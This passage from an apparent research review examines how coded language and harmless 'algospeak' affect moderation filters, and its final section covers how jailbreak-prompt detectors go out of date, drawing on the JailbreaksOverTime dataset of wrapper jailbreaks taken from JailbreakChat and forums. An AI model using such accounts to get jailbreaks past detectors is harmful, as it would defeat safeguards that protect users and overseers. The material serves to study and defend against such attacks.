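Every simulated user in the benchmark was honest, so the results show how much an honest person gains by giving an explanation, but not how much a liar would gain by giving the same one. Researchers could measure this by having honest and dishonest users give identical explanations and checking whether the answers contain anything that only the dishonest users need.

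## How could harmless workarounds make harmful content harder to find?

Slang shifts and malicious users invent their own codes, so filters would struggle with changing language even if harmless users never tried to avoid them. Harmless workarounds add to the problem only if a filter would catch more harmful posts when harmless users wrote plainly. In some circumstances, these workarounds may make harmful posts easier to catch.

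### When disguise stops being a warning sign

If few harmless people disguise their words, a disguised spelling is itself evidence of harm. Imagine a platform with 1,000,000 posts, of which 5,000 are harmful. Suppose that 40% of the harmful posts and 0.1% of the harmless ones use disguised spelling. Write H for "harmful" and D for "disguised". Bayes' rule gives the share of disguised posts that are harmful:

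P(H|D) = P(D|H)P(H) / [P(D|H)P(H) + P(D|not H)P(not H)]

= (0.4 × 0.005) / (0.4 × 0.005 + 0.001 × 0.995) ≈ 0.67.

If harmless use then rises to 3% and nothing else changes, 0.03 replaces 0.001 and the result falls to about 0.06.

| | 0.1% of harmless posts disguised | 3% of harmless posts disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful posts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Disguised harmless posts | 995 | 29,850 |
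| Share of disguised posts that are harmful | 67% | 6% |
| Harmful posts found by reviewing up to 3,000 disguised posts at random | 2,000 | About 190 |

Moderators can check every disguised post in the first case, but fewer than one in ten in the second. They have far more harmless posts to search through, even though the harmful ones are no better disguised. Disguise is still a clue, since 6% of disguised posts are harmful, more than 12 times the base rate of 0.5%. It would become useless only if harmless users disguised 40% of their posts too.

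The 40% is an assumption, and the real share may be lower. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used simulated teenagers' accounts to collect 186,727 videos from the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai. Of the videos they classified as potentially harmful to teenagers, 11% used coded terms. With 11% in place of 40%, the share of disguised posts that are harmful would start at 36% and fall to 2%. But the 11% excludes any harmful videos that their classifier missed because of the disguise.

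When harmless users adopt disguised wording, the filters most affected are those that treat it as a sign of harm. A word list that contains "unalive" does this explicitly. A trained classifier may learn to do it if most of the oddly spelled posts in its training data were harmful. Such a classifier will produce more false alarms as harmless users adopt the spellings, and a deployer who raises the threshold to reduce them will miss more harmful posts.

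Other filters don't treat disguise as a sign of harm. Examples are a filter that converts "k1ll" back to "kill" before judging a post, a guard model that follows a written policy, and a check on a chatbot's output. These filters can still misread a disguised message, but they don't become less reliable just because more harmless users disguise their words.

Whether the change is covariate shift or concept drift also depends on the filter. If a filter detects only whether a post contains a disguised word, the probability that the same input is harmful has fallen from 67% to 6%, which is concept drift. If it uses the whole post, the correct label for each post may be the same as before, and only the mix of posts has changed, which would be covariate shift.

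*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts disguised language into 11 classes by how a reader recovers the meaning, deliberately ignoring the writer's purpose, whether harmful or not. Describing these classes to language models helped them find more of the disguised language in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, but sometimes also led to more false alarms. The paper recommends this kind of detection for initial screening but not for automatic enforcement, because vulnerable people and harmful actors use the same disguises.

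### Ordinary words with second meanings

*New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a harmful use. "Android" has become an insult for people seen as poor or unsophisticated, and "open the box" can mean exposing someone's private information. In a pilot test of 50 sentences with such terms, widely used moderation services detected fewer than 20%. An earlier paper, *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (2017), describes Twitter users who replaced the names of the groups they were attacking with unrelated everyday words.

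As with "accountant", a deployer can't simply block these words. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "#3D", a tag for three-dimensional modelling that some users read as "ED", for eating disorder. It describes a video that promotes disordered eating by combining the tag with an empty bowl, the word "breakfast" and a slow song about wanting a perfect body, each of which is innocent alone.

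Harmless evasion did little to cause these problems. Posts about phones hide the insulting sense of "Android", and posts about modelling hide that of "#3D". Harmless evasion makes harmful content harder to find when it gives a word another meaning. For example, a filter for advertisements for sexual services must now distinguish them from posts by real accountants and from posts by sex workers who call themselves accountants while discussing their day.

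### Labels from people who don't know the term

A classifier learns from human labels, including the mistaken ones. *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) examined 135,556 labelled comments and found that annotators had sometimes marked long sentences containing "MLK", the initials of Martin Luther King, as hate speech. These errors turned up in random spot checks, which did not establish how common they are.

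An unfamiliar coded term could cause the same mistake as "MLK", which isn't a workaround, or the opposite mistake. Annotators who have never seen "unalive" may label a threat as nonsense. Those who know it only as a gentle word for suicide may label a mourner's post correctly but still misread the threat.

Asking several annotators doesn't necessarily help. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) points out that hate speech studies still use annotators who may not know the subject, which can bias labels decided by majority vote. Suppose that each of three annotators independently has a 30% chance of recognizing a coded term. The chance that at least two recognize it is

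3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%,

which is worse than relying on one annotator. If each has an 80% chance, the majority is right 90% of the time.

Hiring people from the relevant community should improve recognition, but it won't settle every label. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing slurs that some members of those communities have reclaimed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The groups were small and untrained, and the posts often gave little indication of who was speaking or why.

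Reclaimed slurs are also an unusually hard case. The meaning of "unalive" is mostly a question of fact, but people who know exactly what a slur means can still disagree about whether a post should stay up. Insiders are therefore probably more useful for decoding a term than for deciding whether its use is harmful. Shaveet and colleagues propose a similar division of labour for eating disorder content, in which people familiar with current content interpret the signals and clinicians assess whether it promotes illness.

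### Posts that disappear from the data

A filter affects which posts are available to train its successor. Suppose the filter removes 90% of the 3,000 plainly worded harmful posts in the example and 20% of the 2,000 disguised ones. Disguised posts then make up 84% of the 1,900 harmful posts still online, but only 13% of the 3,100 it removed.

A deployer that retrains the filter on removed posts will have too few disguised examples. If it instead trains on posts that are still online and labels the unreported ones harmless, it will mislabel up to 1,600 disguised harmful posts.

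*Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of far-right songs on TikTok, offers some indirect evidence. Hateful text in a caption or on screen predicted a post's disappearance better than hateful audio did. Posts that combined a coded tune with ambiguous images disappeared slowly, but the study includes just 65 such posts, and users may have deleted some themselves. The study suggests that the posts left online are a skewed sample, but none of the studies cited here traces how the missing posts affect a retrained filter.

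### Cover from popular terms

Harmful users can also disguise their posts with words that other people have made common. *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter* (2024) found that sellers added popular, harmless hashtags to their advertisements, including one for the Mid-Autumn Festival. The hashtags attract readers and may mislead moderation. However, the number of hashtags can also help identify these advertisements, since the median advertisement had five and the median ordinary tweet had none.

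*Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026) traces a similar pattern in about 305,000 antisemitic posts from more than 15 platforms. The suffix "-maxxing" began in forums for incels, men who believe women have shut them out of sex and romance. It spread into mainstream talk about self-improvement, and extremists then attached it to antisemitic terms. Openly abusive compounds spread much less, and nearly three-quarters of the uses of one group of slurs were on the message board 4chan.

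Benzoni argues that filters based on meaning will miss these terms just as word lists do, because the terms resemble ordinary talk about food or fitness, but the article doesn't test such filters. Because only 30–50% of keyword matches were relevant, Benzoni's research used a language model to sort the posts, and its labels matched human labels well. This suggests that reading the whole post helps, though it doesn't prove that the model handled the most deniable terms well.

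None of these harmful users borrowed a term that harmless people had invented to avoid a filter. But they would have a reason to, because a deployer can't block a popular workaround without hurting the harmless people who use it. In the worked example, blocking every disguised post would at first remove about one harmless post for every two harmful ones. After harmless use rises to 3%, it would remove about 15 harmless posts for every harmful one. A deployer might accept the first ratio but reject the second, which would leave the term available to everyone, including harmful users.

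### How common use can help a filter

When harmless use of disguised terms rises from 0.1% to 3%, a deployer has 30 times as many harmless examples for training a filter. Cui and colleagues included 511 sentences with harmless new terms among the 1,595 training examples for their detector, SeTox, so that it wouldn't treat every new expression as toxic.

They also found that terms from folk culture were the easiest to detect and those from films, television and livestreams the hardest. They attribute this to older terms having already appeared in the language models' training data. Newer models generally did better, which the researchers attribute to more up-to-date knowledge. That may be right, but the newer models also differed in size and general ability.

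A term that many people understand is also easier to look up. SeTox lets a small language model search the web for a doubtful expression before judging the sentence. With search, it could interpret a phrase that came from a televised gala in February 2024, although the model's knowledge ended in October 2023. Without search, the share of harmful sentences it detected fell from 93% to 88%.

However, that test favours search, because Cui and colleagues included a term only if its harmful meaning appeared in the top nine Google results. This excluded codes that a small group had kept to itself. Algospeak should be easier to look up than those codes, because a wide audience has to understand it.

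A popular term can have more than one meaning, though. Benzoni describes a word for processed food that began as part of an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some people still use it that way, while others just mean junk food. A search can find both uses but can't show which meaning a writer intended.

A filter that reads context may not need to recognize a coded word. "I'll unalive you after school, and bring your brother" sounds like a threat even with a blank in place of "unalive". The classifier used by Zhou and colleagues combined video frames, speech, on-screen text and metadata such as the title, and correctly classified 94% of its test videos. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) criticized the abuse detectors of its time for relying instead on prominent keywords such as slurs and profanity.

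If a context-reading filter flagged 90% of the disguised harmful posts in the worked example and 3% of the disguised harmless ones, it would flag 1,800 harmful posts and about 900 harmless ones once harmless disguise is common. Moderators could review them all, and 67% would be harmful, as before. The filter is 30 times as likely to flag a harmful post as a harmless one, which exactly offsets the thirtyfold rise in harmless disguise.

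A real filter may not distinguish the posts that well, and context can also cause errors. SeTox identified "little fairy" as an insult in one sentence but classified the sentence as safe because the surrounding words were playful.

### When a filter changes the data it learns from

Retraining the filter is the usual response to changing language, but people may then change their wording again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that alter what they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification, in which people change their behavior to get a better result from a classifier, is a special case.

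Let θ stand for a filter's settings and D(θ) for the posts people write while that filter is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the filter judges a post z. Each round of retraining chooses the settings that would have worked best on posts written under the previous filter:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A stable point is a filter that retraining leaves unchanged. A social media platform's filter could reach one while people still used workarounds. Harmless users might keep writing "unalive", harmful users might occasionally write it too, and the filter would give the word a weight that matched this mix of uses.

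Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on how strongly people react. Let θ now be the filter's estimate of how many posts with a certain coded term are harmful, as a share between 0 and 1. Suppose that harmful users abandon the term as the filter becomes more suspicious, so that the true share is 0.6 − kθ. Retraining then gives

θₜ₊₁ = 0.6 − kθₜ.

If k is 0.5 and the filter starts at 0, its next estimates are 0.6, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375, and they eventually settle at 0.4. If k is 1, the estimates alternate between 0.6 and 0 forever, because harmful users leave each time the estimate rises and return each time it falls.

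Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data move when the filter changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. In the example, with squared error as the loss, the condition is k < 1. They also simulated loan applicants who altered details such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly, but not when they reacted strongly.

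Even strong reactions needn't prevent convergence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a penalty δ that pulls each prediction towards zero, so that the example becomes

θₜ₊₁ = (0.6 − kθₜ)/(1 + δ).

With k at 1.5, ordinary retraining would never settle, but with δ at 1 the estimate converges to about 0.17. The true share at that point is about 0.34, so the filter underestimates the harm by half. Hardt shows how to correct for the penalty by measuring the strength of the reaction from two consecutive rounds of retraining. In this example, the corrected estimate would be 0.24, the stable point without the penalty.

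These results may not carry over to coded language. Hardt's proof covers cases where a filter changes how often each kind of input appears, but not cases where it brings in previously absent inputs, such as newly invented spellings. People can also react abruptly, as when Weibo users switched to a substitute within hours of a block.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same filter always produces the same data, but a habit such as writing "unalive" can outlast the filter that prompted it. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let people's response depend on their current behaviour as well as on the filter, and allow some groups to adapt faster than others. They prove that retraining can still converge under certain conditions. But if language also keeps changing for reasons unrelated to the filter, Hardt's analysis shows there may be no single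 stable point.

A filter can be stable without being the best option. A platform might settle on a filter that is strict about "kill" while most harmless users write "unalive". If the filter were more lenient, those users might return to the plain word, and disguise would again be a better sign of harm. Retraining on current posts wouldn't reveal this, because they were all written under the strict filter. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) proves a similar result for recommendation systems, showing that when users adapt strategically, data gathered under one algorithm may not support reliable conclusions about another.

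Faulty labels can make the filter that retraining settles on even worse. If a deployer assumes that every post left up is harmless, the disguised threats that the filter missed enter the deployer's data as examples of harmless posts. Retraining may then settle on a filter that misses most disguised threats but still scores well on that data.

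## What do tests on social media language show about missed harm and false alarms?

Commercial moderation services miss most posts whose harm depends on an unfamiliar term, while recent language models catch most of them. False alarms are rare in tests where the rest of the post makes the meaning clear, but common with reclaimed slurs, whose meaning depends on who is speaking.

### Altered spellings that people really wrote

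Researchers used to test filters mainly on program-generated misspellings. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, instead collected more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had written. Their algorithm, ANTHRO, put these spellings into other texts to change the decisions of classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from the late 2010s. It succeeded about 83% of the time against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa.

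ANTHRO searched for spellings that change a classifier's decision, so these figures don't mean that 83% of oddly spelled posts get past a filter. A TikTok user who copies a spelling from another video usually has no idea whether it works. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which presents a database of human-written alterations, defines a perturbation as any altered version x′ of a text x. An adversarial example must also change the classifier's decision, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x). "Seggs" is a perturbation of "sex" whether or not a filter recognizes it.

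The collection was also useful for defence. Le and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on altered texts, and it handled variants of toxic wording better than Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments.

### Toxic Chinese neologisms

A respelled word keeps most of its letters, so a filter can often match it to the original. Many of the 974 Chinese terms that Cui and colleagues collected offer no such clue, because they are ordinary words with a second, harmful meaning. The researchers tested filters on 624 sentences with new terms, 490 of them harmful and 134 harmless, and, for comparison, on 368 sentences without new terms, 164 of them harmful.

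The tests covered five commercial moderation services, several general language models and SeTox, the researchers' own small model, which can search the web. The last two columns below are derived from the published accuracy scores.

| System | Harmful sentences with a new term caught | Ordinary harmful sentences caught | Harmless sentences with a new term flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 0% | 0% | 0 of 134 |
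| Perspective API | 6% | 43% | 2 of 134 |
| Tencent | 17% | 39% | 6 of 134 |
| Alibaba Cloud (comments) | 21% | 32% | 8 of 134 |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 87% | 0 of 134 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 93% | 4 of 134 |
| SeTox | 93% | 90% | 2 of 134 |

A second Alibaba Cloud service caught 26% of the harmful sentences with new terms, the most of any commercial service. The table omits it because its published scores for ordinary sentences contradict one another.

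Perspective API, Tencent's service and GPT-4o did far worse on new terms than on ordinary wording. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model from Google, did about equally well on both. Baidu's service flagged nothing, so its failure can't be due to new wording. Its settings may not have suited the task.

The ordinary sentences came from an existing hate speech dataset, whereas a language model seems to have written the harmful ones with new terms. Its instructions were to convey the harm through the new term alone, without other abusive words. Real posts often contain more clues, such as a hostile reply or the target's name, so the commercial services might do better on them.

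Almost 80% of the test sentences were harmful, so even a low false alarm rate could produce mostly wrong flags where harm is rarer. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 sentences with such terms and only 100 are harmful. At the rates in the table, SeTox would catch 93 of those but also flag about 148 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. The figure of 148 is rough because it is based on two false alarms in 134 harmless sentences.

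### How SeTox uses a search engine

SeTox checks a sentence for terms that might have an unfamiliar meaning. If it finds one, it searches Google for that term. It then processes the sentence again with text from the results, labels it safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. If it finds no such term, it labels the sentence without searching.

Cui and colleagues taught this procedure to Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. They paired each training sentence that contained a new term with the right query, saved search results and an explanation that a larger model had written from those results. They trained SeTox only on the parts it had to produce, which were the query, the label and the explanation. They seem to have divided the 974 terms between 484 training sentences and 490 test sentences, so SeTox could not succeed by memorizing the harmful terms.

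Before the training, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B to define each term and had people check its answers. This let them measure how well each version handled familiar and unfamiliar terms separately.

| Version | Harmful sentences caught: terms the original model knew | Harmful sentences caught: terms it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 52% |
| Trained without search | 91% | 85% |
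| Trained with search | 92% | 94% |

Most of the improvement came from training, even for unfamiliar terms. Search added nine percentage points for those and only one for terms the model already knew. However, the version without search had trained on explanations based on search results, so it had still learned from the web indirectly. The other language models in the test had neither this training nor a search tool, so their scores don't show how Gemini 3 Flash would perform if it could look terms up.

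Search also improved the explanations. The version without search correctly flagged a phrase that means "deep well ice" and sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill", but its output described the phrase as mocking emotionally distant people. A moderator who relied on that explanation to judge an appeal would misunderstand the insult.

SeTox can also search for the wrong term. It picked out exactly the right term in 75% of the test sentences, and a longer phrase containing the term in another 16%. In one failure, it cut a swear word in half, joined the second half to the next word, and searched for the meaningless string.

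### Detecting coded language is not detecting harm

SeTox classifies sentences as harmful or not, while the detectors that Firoozfar and colleagues tested were meant to flag posts containing coded language of any kind. The researchers collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts between October 2025 and May 2026. Two annotators marked every coded expression and agreed closely on which posts contained one.

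The taxonomy sorts these expressions into 11 classes. The researchers compared how language models performed with its definitions in the prompt and without any taxonomy. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Some posts belong to more than one class.

| How the expression hides its meaning | Posts | Found without taxonomy | Found with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered letters | 151 | 80% | 94% |
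| Similar sound | 331 | 65% | 76% |
| Abbreviation | 240 | 59% | 72% |
| Reversible code, such as numbers for letters | 63 | 59% | 95% |
| Existing word or sign with a new agreed meaning | 128 | 56% | 71% |
| New word made from recognizable parts | 56 | 52% | 82% |
| Nickname for a particular person, company or platform | 29 | 62% | 100% |
| Roundabout description | 135 | 65% | 76% |
| Metaphor or association | 45 | 73% | 93% |
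| Emoji or other symbol | 72 | 83% | 93% |
| Another language or script | 10 | 40% | 80% |

The taxonomy raised GPT-5.4's overall accuracy from 78.5% to 84.3%. Accuracy rose by more than 35 percentage points in three classes: other languages or scripts, nicknames and reversible codes. The first two contained only 10 and 29 posts, so their figures are less reliable. The gain for reversible codes may be so large because a model can often solve a code if it checks for one. Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 missed 29% of posts that gave an existing word or sign, such as "accountant", a new meaning, which decoding cannot reveal.

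The benefit varied by model. Accuracy rose from 79.8% to 82.8% for DeepSeek V4, but only from 82.2% to 83.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also tried four older taxonomies, and two of them made GPT-5.4 less accurate than no taxonomy. One was Calhoun and Fawcett's account of TikTok, written to describe people's language rather than to guide a detector.

The new taxonomy raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 58% to 70% on 800 Chinese restaurant and other Google Maps reviews that a separate team had collected and labelled. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend entirely on the researchers' own data.

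Judging from the published averages, GPT-5.4 found about 60% of the English posts with coded language without the taxonomy and 77% with it. The taxonomy also raised the share of posts without coded language that were wrongly flagged, from about 7% to 10%. These false alarms matter more on a real platform, where coded language is probably rarer than in this test. Here, 45% of posts contained it because the researchers had searched for it.

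If 3% of 10,000 posts contained coded language, GPT-5.4 with the taxonomy would correctly flag about 230 posts and wrongly flag about 970. If 6% of coded posts were harmful, as in the earlier example where harmless disguise had become common, about 14 of the 230 would be harmful. The annotators labelled how a post conveyed its meaning, not whether it broke a rule, so the 84% accuracy does not measure how well GPT-5.4 would distinguish a mourner from someone making a threat.

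### Real and invented slang for opioids

Opioid slang is a more realistic test of false alarms, because many of the terms are common words that rarely refer to drugs. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, searched a random 1% of all tweets from September 2022 for several such words. "Smack", which can mean heroin, appeared in 5,895 tweets, but only 28 of them were about opioids. A word list containing it would therefore flag about 210 tweets for every relevant one.

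Language models did far better. GPT-5 flagged 30 tweets, of which 25 were about opioids and five were too ambiguous for the annotator to classify. It missed three relevant tweets and flagged none of the 5,765 that were clearly unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only one relevant tweet, but flagged 20 clearly unrelated tweets and 25 ambiguous ones. These numbers are more informative about false alarms than those from SeTox's test, because the researchers kept the natural proportion of relevant and irrelevant tweets.

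Carpenter and colleagues also tested invented slang. They took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 unrelated tweets with the same ambiguous words, such as "smack" and "blues". They replaced those words with the names of Pokémon and asked four language models which tweets were about opioids.

On the original tweets, the models were right at least 90% of the time. After the replacement, they found on average only 59% of the 80 opioid tweets. They still raised only about one false alarm among the 80 unrelated tweets. When the models couldn't interpret a word, they usually treated the tweet as innocent.

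This comparison isolates the effect of an unfamiliar term better than the Chinese test does, because the rest of each tweet stayed the same. But Pokémon names aren't meaningless to a language model, and a tweet that seems to mention a game character may mislead it more than an unknown word would. The models also saw each tweet on its own. A deployer could compare thousands of posts with the same new term and use the ones that are easy to interpret to work out what it means in the others.

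Errors in human judgment also limit this kind of test. All four models classified one tweet as opioid-related when the annotator had not. The annotator later discovered that an unfamiliar name in the tweet referred to a company that had made codeine cough syrup. The models were probably right, but the test counted their answers as errors.

As with the taxonomy, a post can be about the target subject without being harmful. For example, one tweet that the models correctly identified promised to fight the opioid epidemic. Carpenter and colleagues want to use such tweets to track overdose trends across the population, and they oppose using language models to automate censorship or profile individuals.

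### Videos with clues outside the text

A filter that reads only text can miss harmful videos and flag harmless ones because it lacks the context that the pictures provide. Zhou and colleagues compared several classifiers for detecting videos on Douyin and Kwai that were potentially harmful to teenagers. A text-only classifier missed 18% of the harmful videos and flagged 25% of the harmless ones, while one that combined text with video missed 9% and flagged 6%.

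The researchers also examined 1,755 harmful videos by hand to see how creators disguised them. Some videos used coded terms, such as "dimple art" for self-harm. About twice as many (23%) used irrelevant slogans, large numbers of emojis or visual effects to distract from the harmful part. A filter that recognized every coded term would still have to deal with these distractions.

In January 2026, the researchers checked the videos they had collected the previous month and found that 96% of those on Kwai and 83% of those on Douyin were still online. They report that disguised videos were more likely than undisguised ones to stay online through the first month, but the main text doesn't give separate rates for the two groups. Disguise may not be the only reason for the difference, because the undisguised videos included explicit footage with blunt captions, which moderators might have removed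 sooner anyway.

The number of harmful videos is also uncertain. The final classifier flagged 10,268 of 168,165 recommended videos, or 6.1%. In testing, it had wrongly flagged six of 175 harmless videos. If it wrongly flagged harmless videos at that rate in the recommended feeds, more than half of the 10,268 would be false alarms. The true rate may be much lower, since the classifier flagged none of 8,551 videos from the apps' restricted mode for young people. But those videos had already passed a strict selection and were probably easier to recognize as harmless.

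Eating disorder videos raise similar problems. Shaveet and colleagues propose a dataset for studying these videos but don't test a detector. They describe posts that pair the word "accountability" with pictures of deer, which romanticize frailty. Members of the community understand these posts as an invitation to report their height and weight in the comments. A text filter would receive only the word "accountability", which is too common to block.

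The signals also change quickly. Shaveet and colleagues say that pictures of Korean pop stars have become common in this content since the early 2020s. A filter could therefore score well on an old collection of videos and still miss many current ones, so the researchers want to keep adding new videos to the dataset.

### False alarms with reclaimed slurs

A filter that relies too heavily on individual words can both miss coded hatred and flag harmless posts. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often treated the names of groups, such as "black", as signs of hate speech. They missed hateful messages that used coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and wrongly flagged posts that argued against hate speech or used reclaimed slurs.

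More recently, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models, four models made for moderation, and Perspective API on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled the posts. About 59% used the slur in a reclaimed sense, such as to express pride or friendship.

WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers designed it mainly to check chatbot conversations, so the result shows the danger of using it on social media posts, not that it fails at its intended job.

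No system agreed well with the community's judgments. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across all three slurs, scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. They were lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where only one model scored above zero, at 0.04. A system that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

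Part of the disagreement between the models and the human annotators may come from how the researchers asked the question. The annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the community that had reclaimed the slur. The models' basic prompt didn't mention this, but the prompt with definitions did, so some of the improvement with the second prompt could come from that added fact rather than the definitions. The annotators also often disagreed with one another, so even a very good model could not have matched all their labels.

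The longer prompt made two models less accurate. Google's ShieldGemma improved, but partly because it gave lower estimates overall of the probability that a post broke the rules. Its average estimate fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A deployer who switched to the longer prompt would see fewer false alarms but probably miss more abuse. Chance and Chang conclude that the model didn't get better at telling the two uses apart, although the larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests it may have improved slightly.

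The audit used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which are all old now, so current models may do better. But even a stronger model can't determine who wrote a post unless the post or the deployer provides that information. This limit probably explains why the audit's results are so much worse than those for "smack". The other words in a tweet usually show whether "smack" means heroin or a blow, but the same sentence with a slur can be friendly from one person and hostile from another.

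Most posts with "unalive" are probably closer to the "smack" tweets, since a tribute to a dead brother rarely reads like a threat. Chance and Chang expect filters to have trouble with young people's slang because it changes faster than filters do, but they didn't test this. Posts by the youngest speakers, Generation Alpha, are also particularly hard for annotators, since the adults who label them may not know the words.

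### Does harmless use make filters miss more harm?

These tests can't answer this question because none of them varies how many harmless people use a term. Cui and colleagues compared new terms with ordinary wording, and Carpenter and colleagues compared real slang with invented slang. Both comparisons show that unfamiliar wording can make a filter miss what it is meant to catch, but the results would have been the same even if no harmless person had ever disguised a word to get past a filter.

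An experiment could isolate the effect of harmless use by training the same filter on two versions of the same posts. In one version, 0.1% of the harmless posts would contain coded terms. In the other, researchers would replace plain words with those terms until the share reached 3%, leaving the harmful posts unchanged. They would then test each filter on new posts with the same share of harmless coded posts as its training data, setting the thresholds so that both flagged the same number of posts for review. If the filter trained on more harmless coded posts missed more harmful ones, harmless use would be the cause, since nothing else had changed.

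A test with 1,000 harmful posts would be large enough to detect a moderate effect, such as a rise from 30% to 35% in the share missed. Researchers should repeat the experiment with different kinds of filter, since one that treats odd spelling as a warning sign might get worse while one that analyzes the whole post improves. They should also compare accurate labels with labels that count every post left online as harmless, as may happen in some deployers' data.

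This experiment keeps the harmful posts fixed, so it would not measure whether harmful users adopt a term because harmless users have made it popular. To measure that effect, researchers would need to follow real terms over time and compare those that became popular among harmless users with similar ones that stayed rare. Suppose a filter's miss rate for harmful posts rose from 40% to 60% for the popular terms and from 40% to 50% for the rare ones. If the two groups were otherwise alike, harmless popularity would account for about 10 points of the 20-point rise. Popularity could also lower the miss rate, since a popular term is more likely to attract the deployer's attention.

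To count the harm the filter missed, researchers would have to include posts it didn't flag. Randomly sampling a whole platform would be inefficient. If 0.5% of all posts were harmful, labelling 5,000 of them would find only about 25 harmful ones. If researchers instead labelled 5,000 posts containing a coded term, of which perhaps 6% were harmful, they would find about 300.

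## How quickly do detectors of jailbreak prompts go out of date?

A jailbreak detector can get slightly worse for months and then fail suddenly when a new kind of attack appears. In the most detailed study, a detector trained on one month of prompts from 2023 missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A version retrained every week missed almost none of these jailbreaks, but it caught only about one in ten machine-generated attacks of kinds that weren't in its training data.

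### Ten months of prompts

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests from February to December 2023. They included only human-written, single-message jailbreaks that could be wrapped around many different harmful requests.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks simulate what people might have sent. The researchers took 76 wrappers from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them, and estimated each day's votes from archived copies of the site. They drew ten wrappers at random for each day, weighting about half the draws towards wrappers with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest towards those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The other 900 jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts shared on forums and similar sites, which the researchers relabelled. They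 put a different harmful request into nearly every wrapper.

The benign requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. To find any jailbreaks among them, the researchers generated an answer to each request and ran a moderation tool on the answers. They read the 1,200 requests whose answers the tool flagged and found 54 jailbreaks.

### What the detector missed

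The detector is a small language model with about 3 billion parameters that classifies a prompt before the chatbot answers it. This table gives the share of jailbreaks the detector missed at two false positive rates.

| Retraining after the first month | Period tested | Missed at a 1% false positive rate | Missed at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All later months | 2.0% | 4.2% |
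| Weekly, with human labels | All later months | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with its own labels | All later months | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| None | Last month | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Weekly, with its own labels | Last month | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The rise to 5.5% therefore applies at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Over ten training runs, the detector that was not retrained had a margin of error of about two percentage points, so its disadvantage over the whole period is clear at a false positive rate of 0.1% but not at 1%.

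The difference between the two false positive rates matters because jailbreaks are rare. The 54 found in WildChat were about 0.27% of the requests there. At that base rate, about 73% of the prompts the retrained detector flags would be jailbreaks if its false positive rate were 0.1%, but only 22% if it were 1%. The true base rate may be higher, since the check could find only jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer.

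Piet and colleagues also tracked the fixed detector's false positive rate as benign requests changed, but describe it only as remaining "relatively low". Their tables don't show how it changed, because they compare missed jailbreaks at a chosen false positive rate. A deployer has to set the threshold in advance, then label some new prompts to find out whether the false positive rate has changed.

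### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Self-training needs human labels only at the start:

1. People label the prompts from the first month, and the researchers train the detector on them.
2. The detector labels the prompts that arrive during the next week.
3. The researchers treat those labels as correct, add the prompts to the earlier ones and retrain the detector.
4. The new version labels the following week's prompts, and the cycle repeats.

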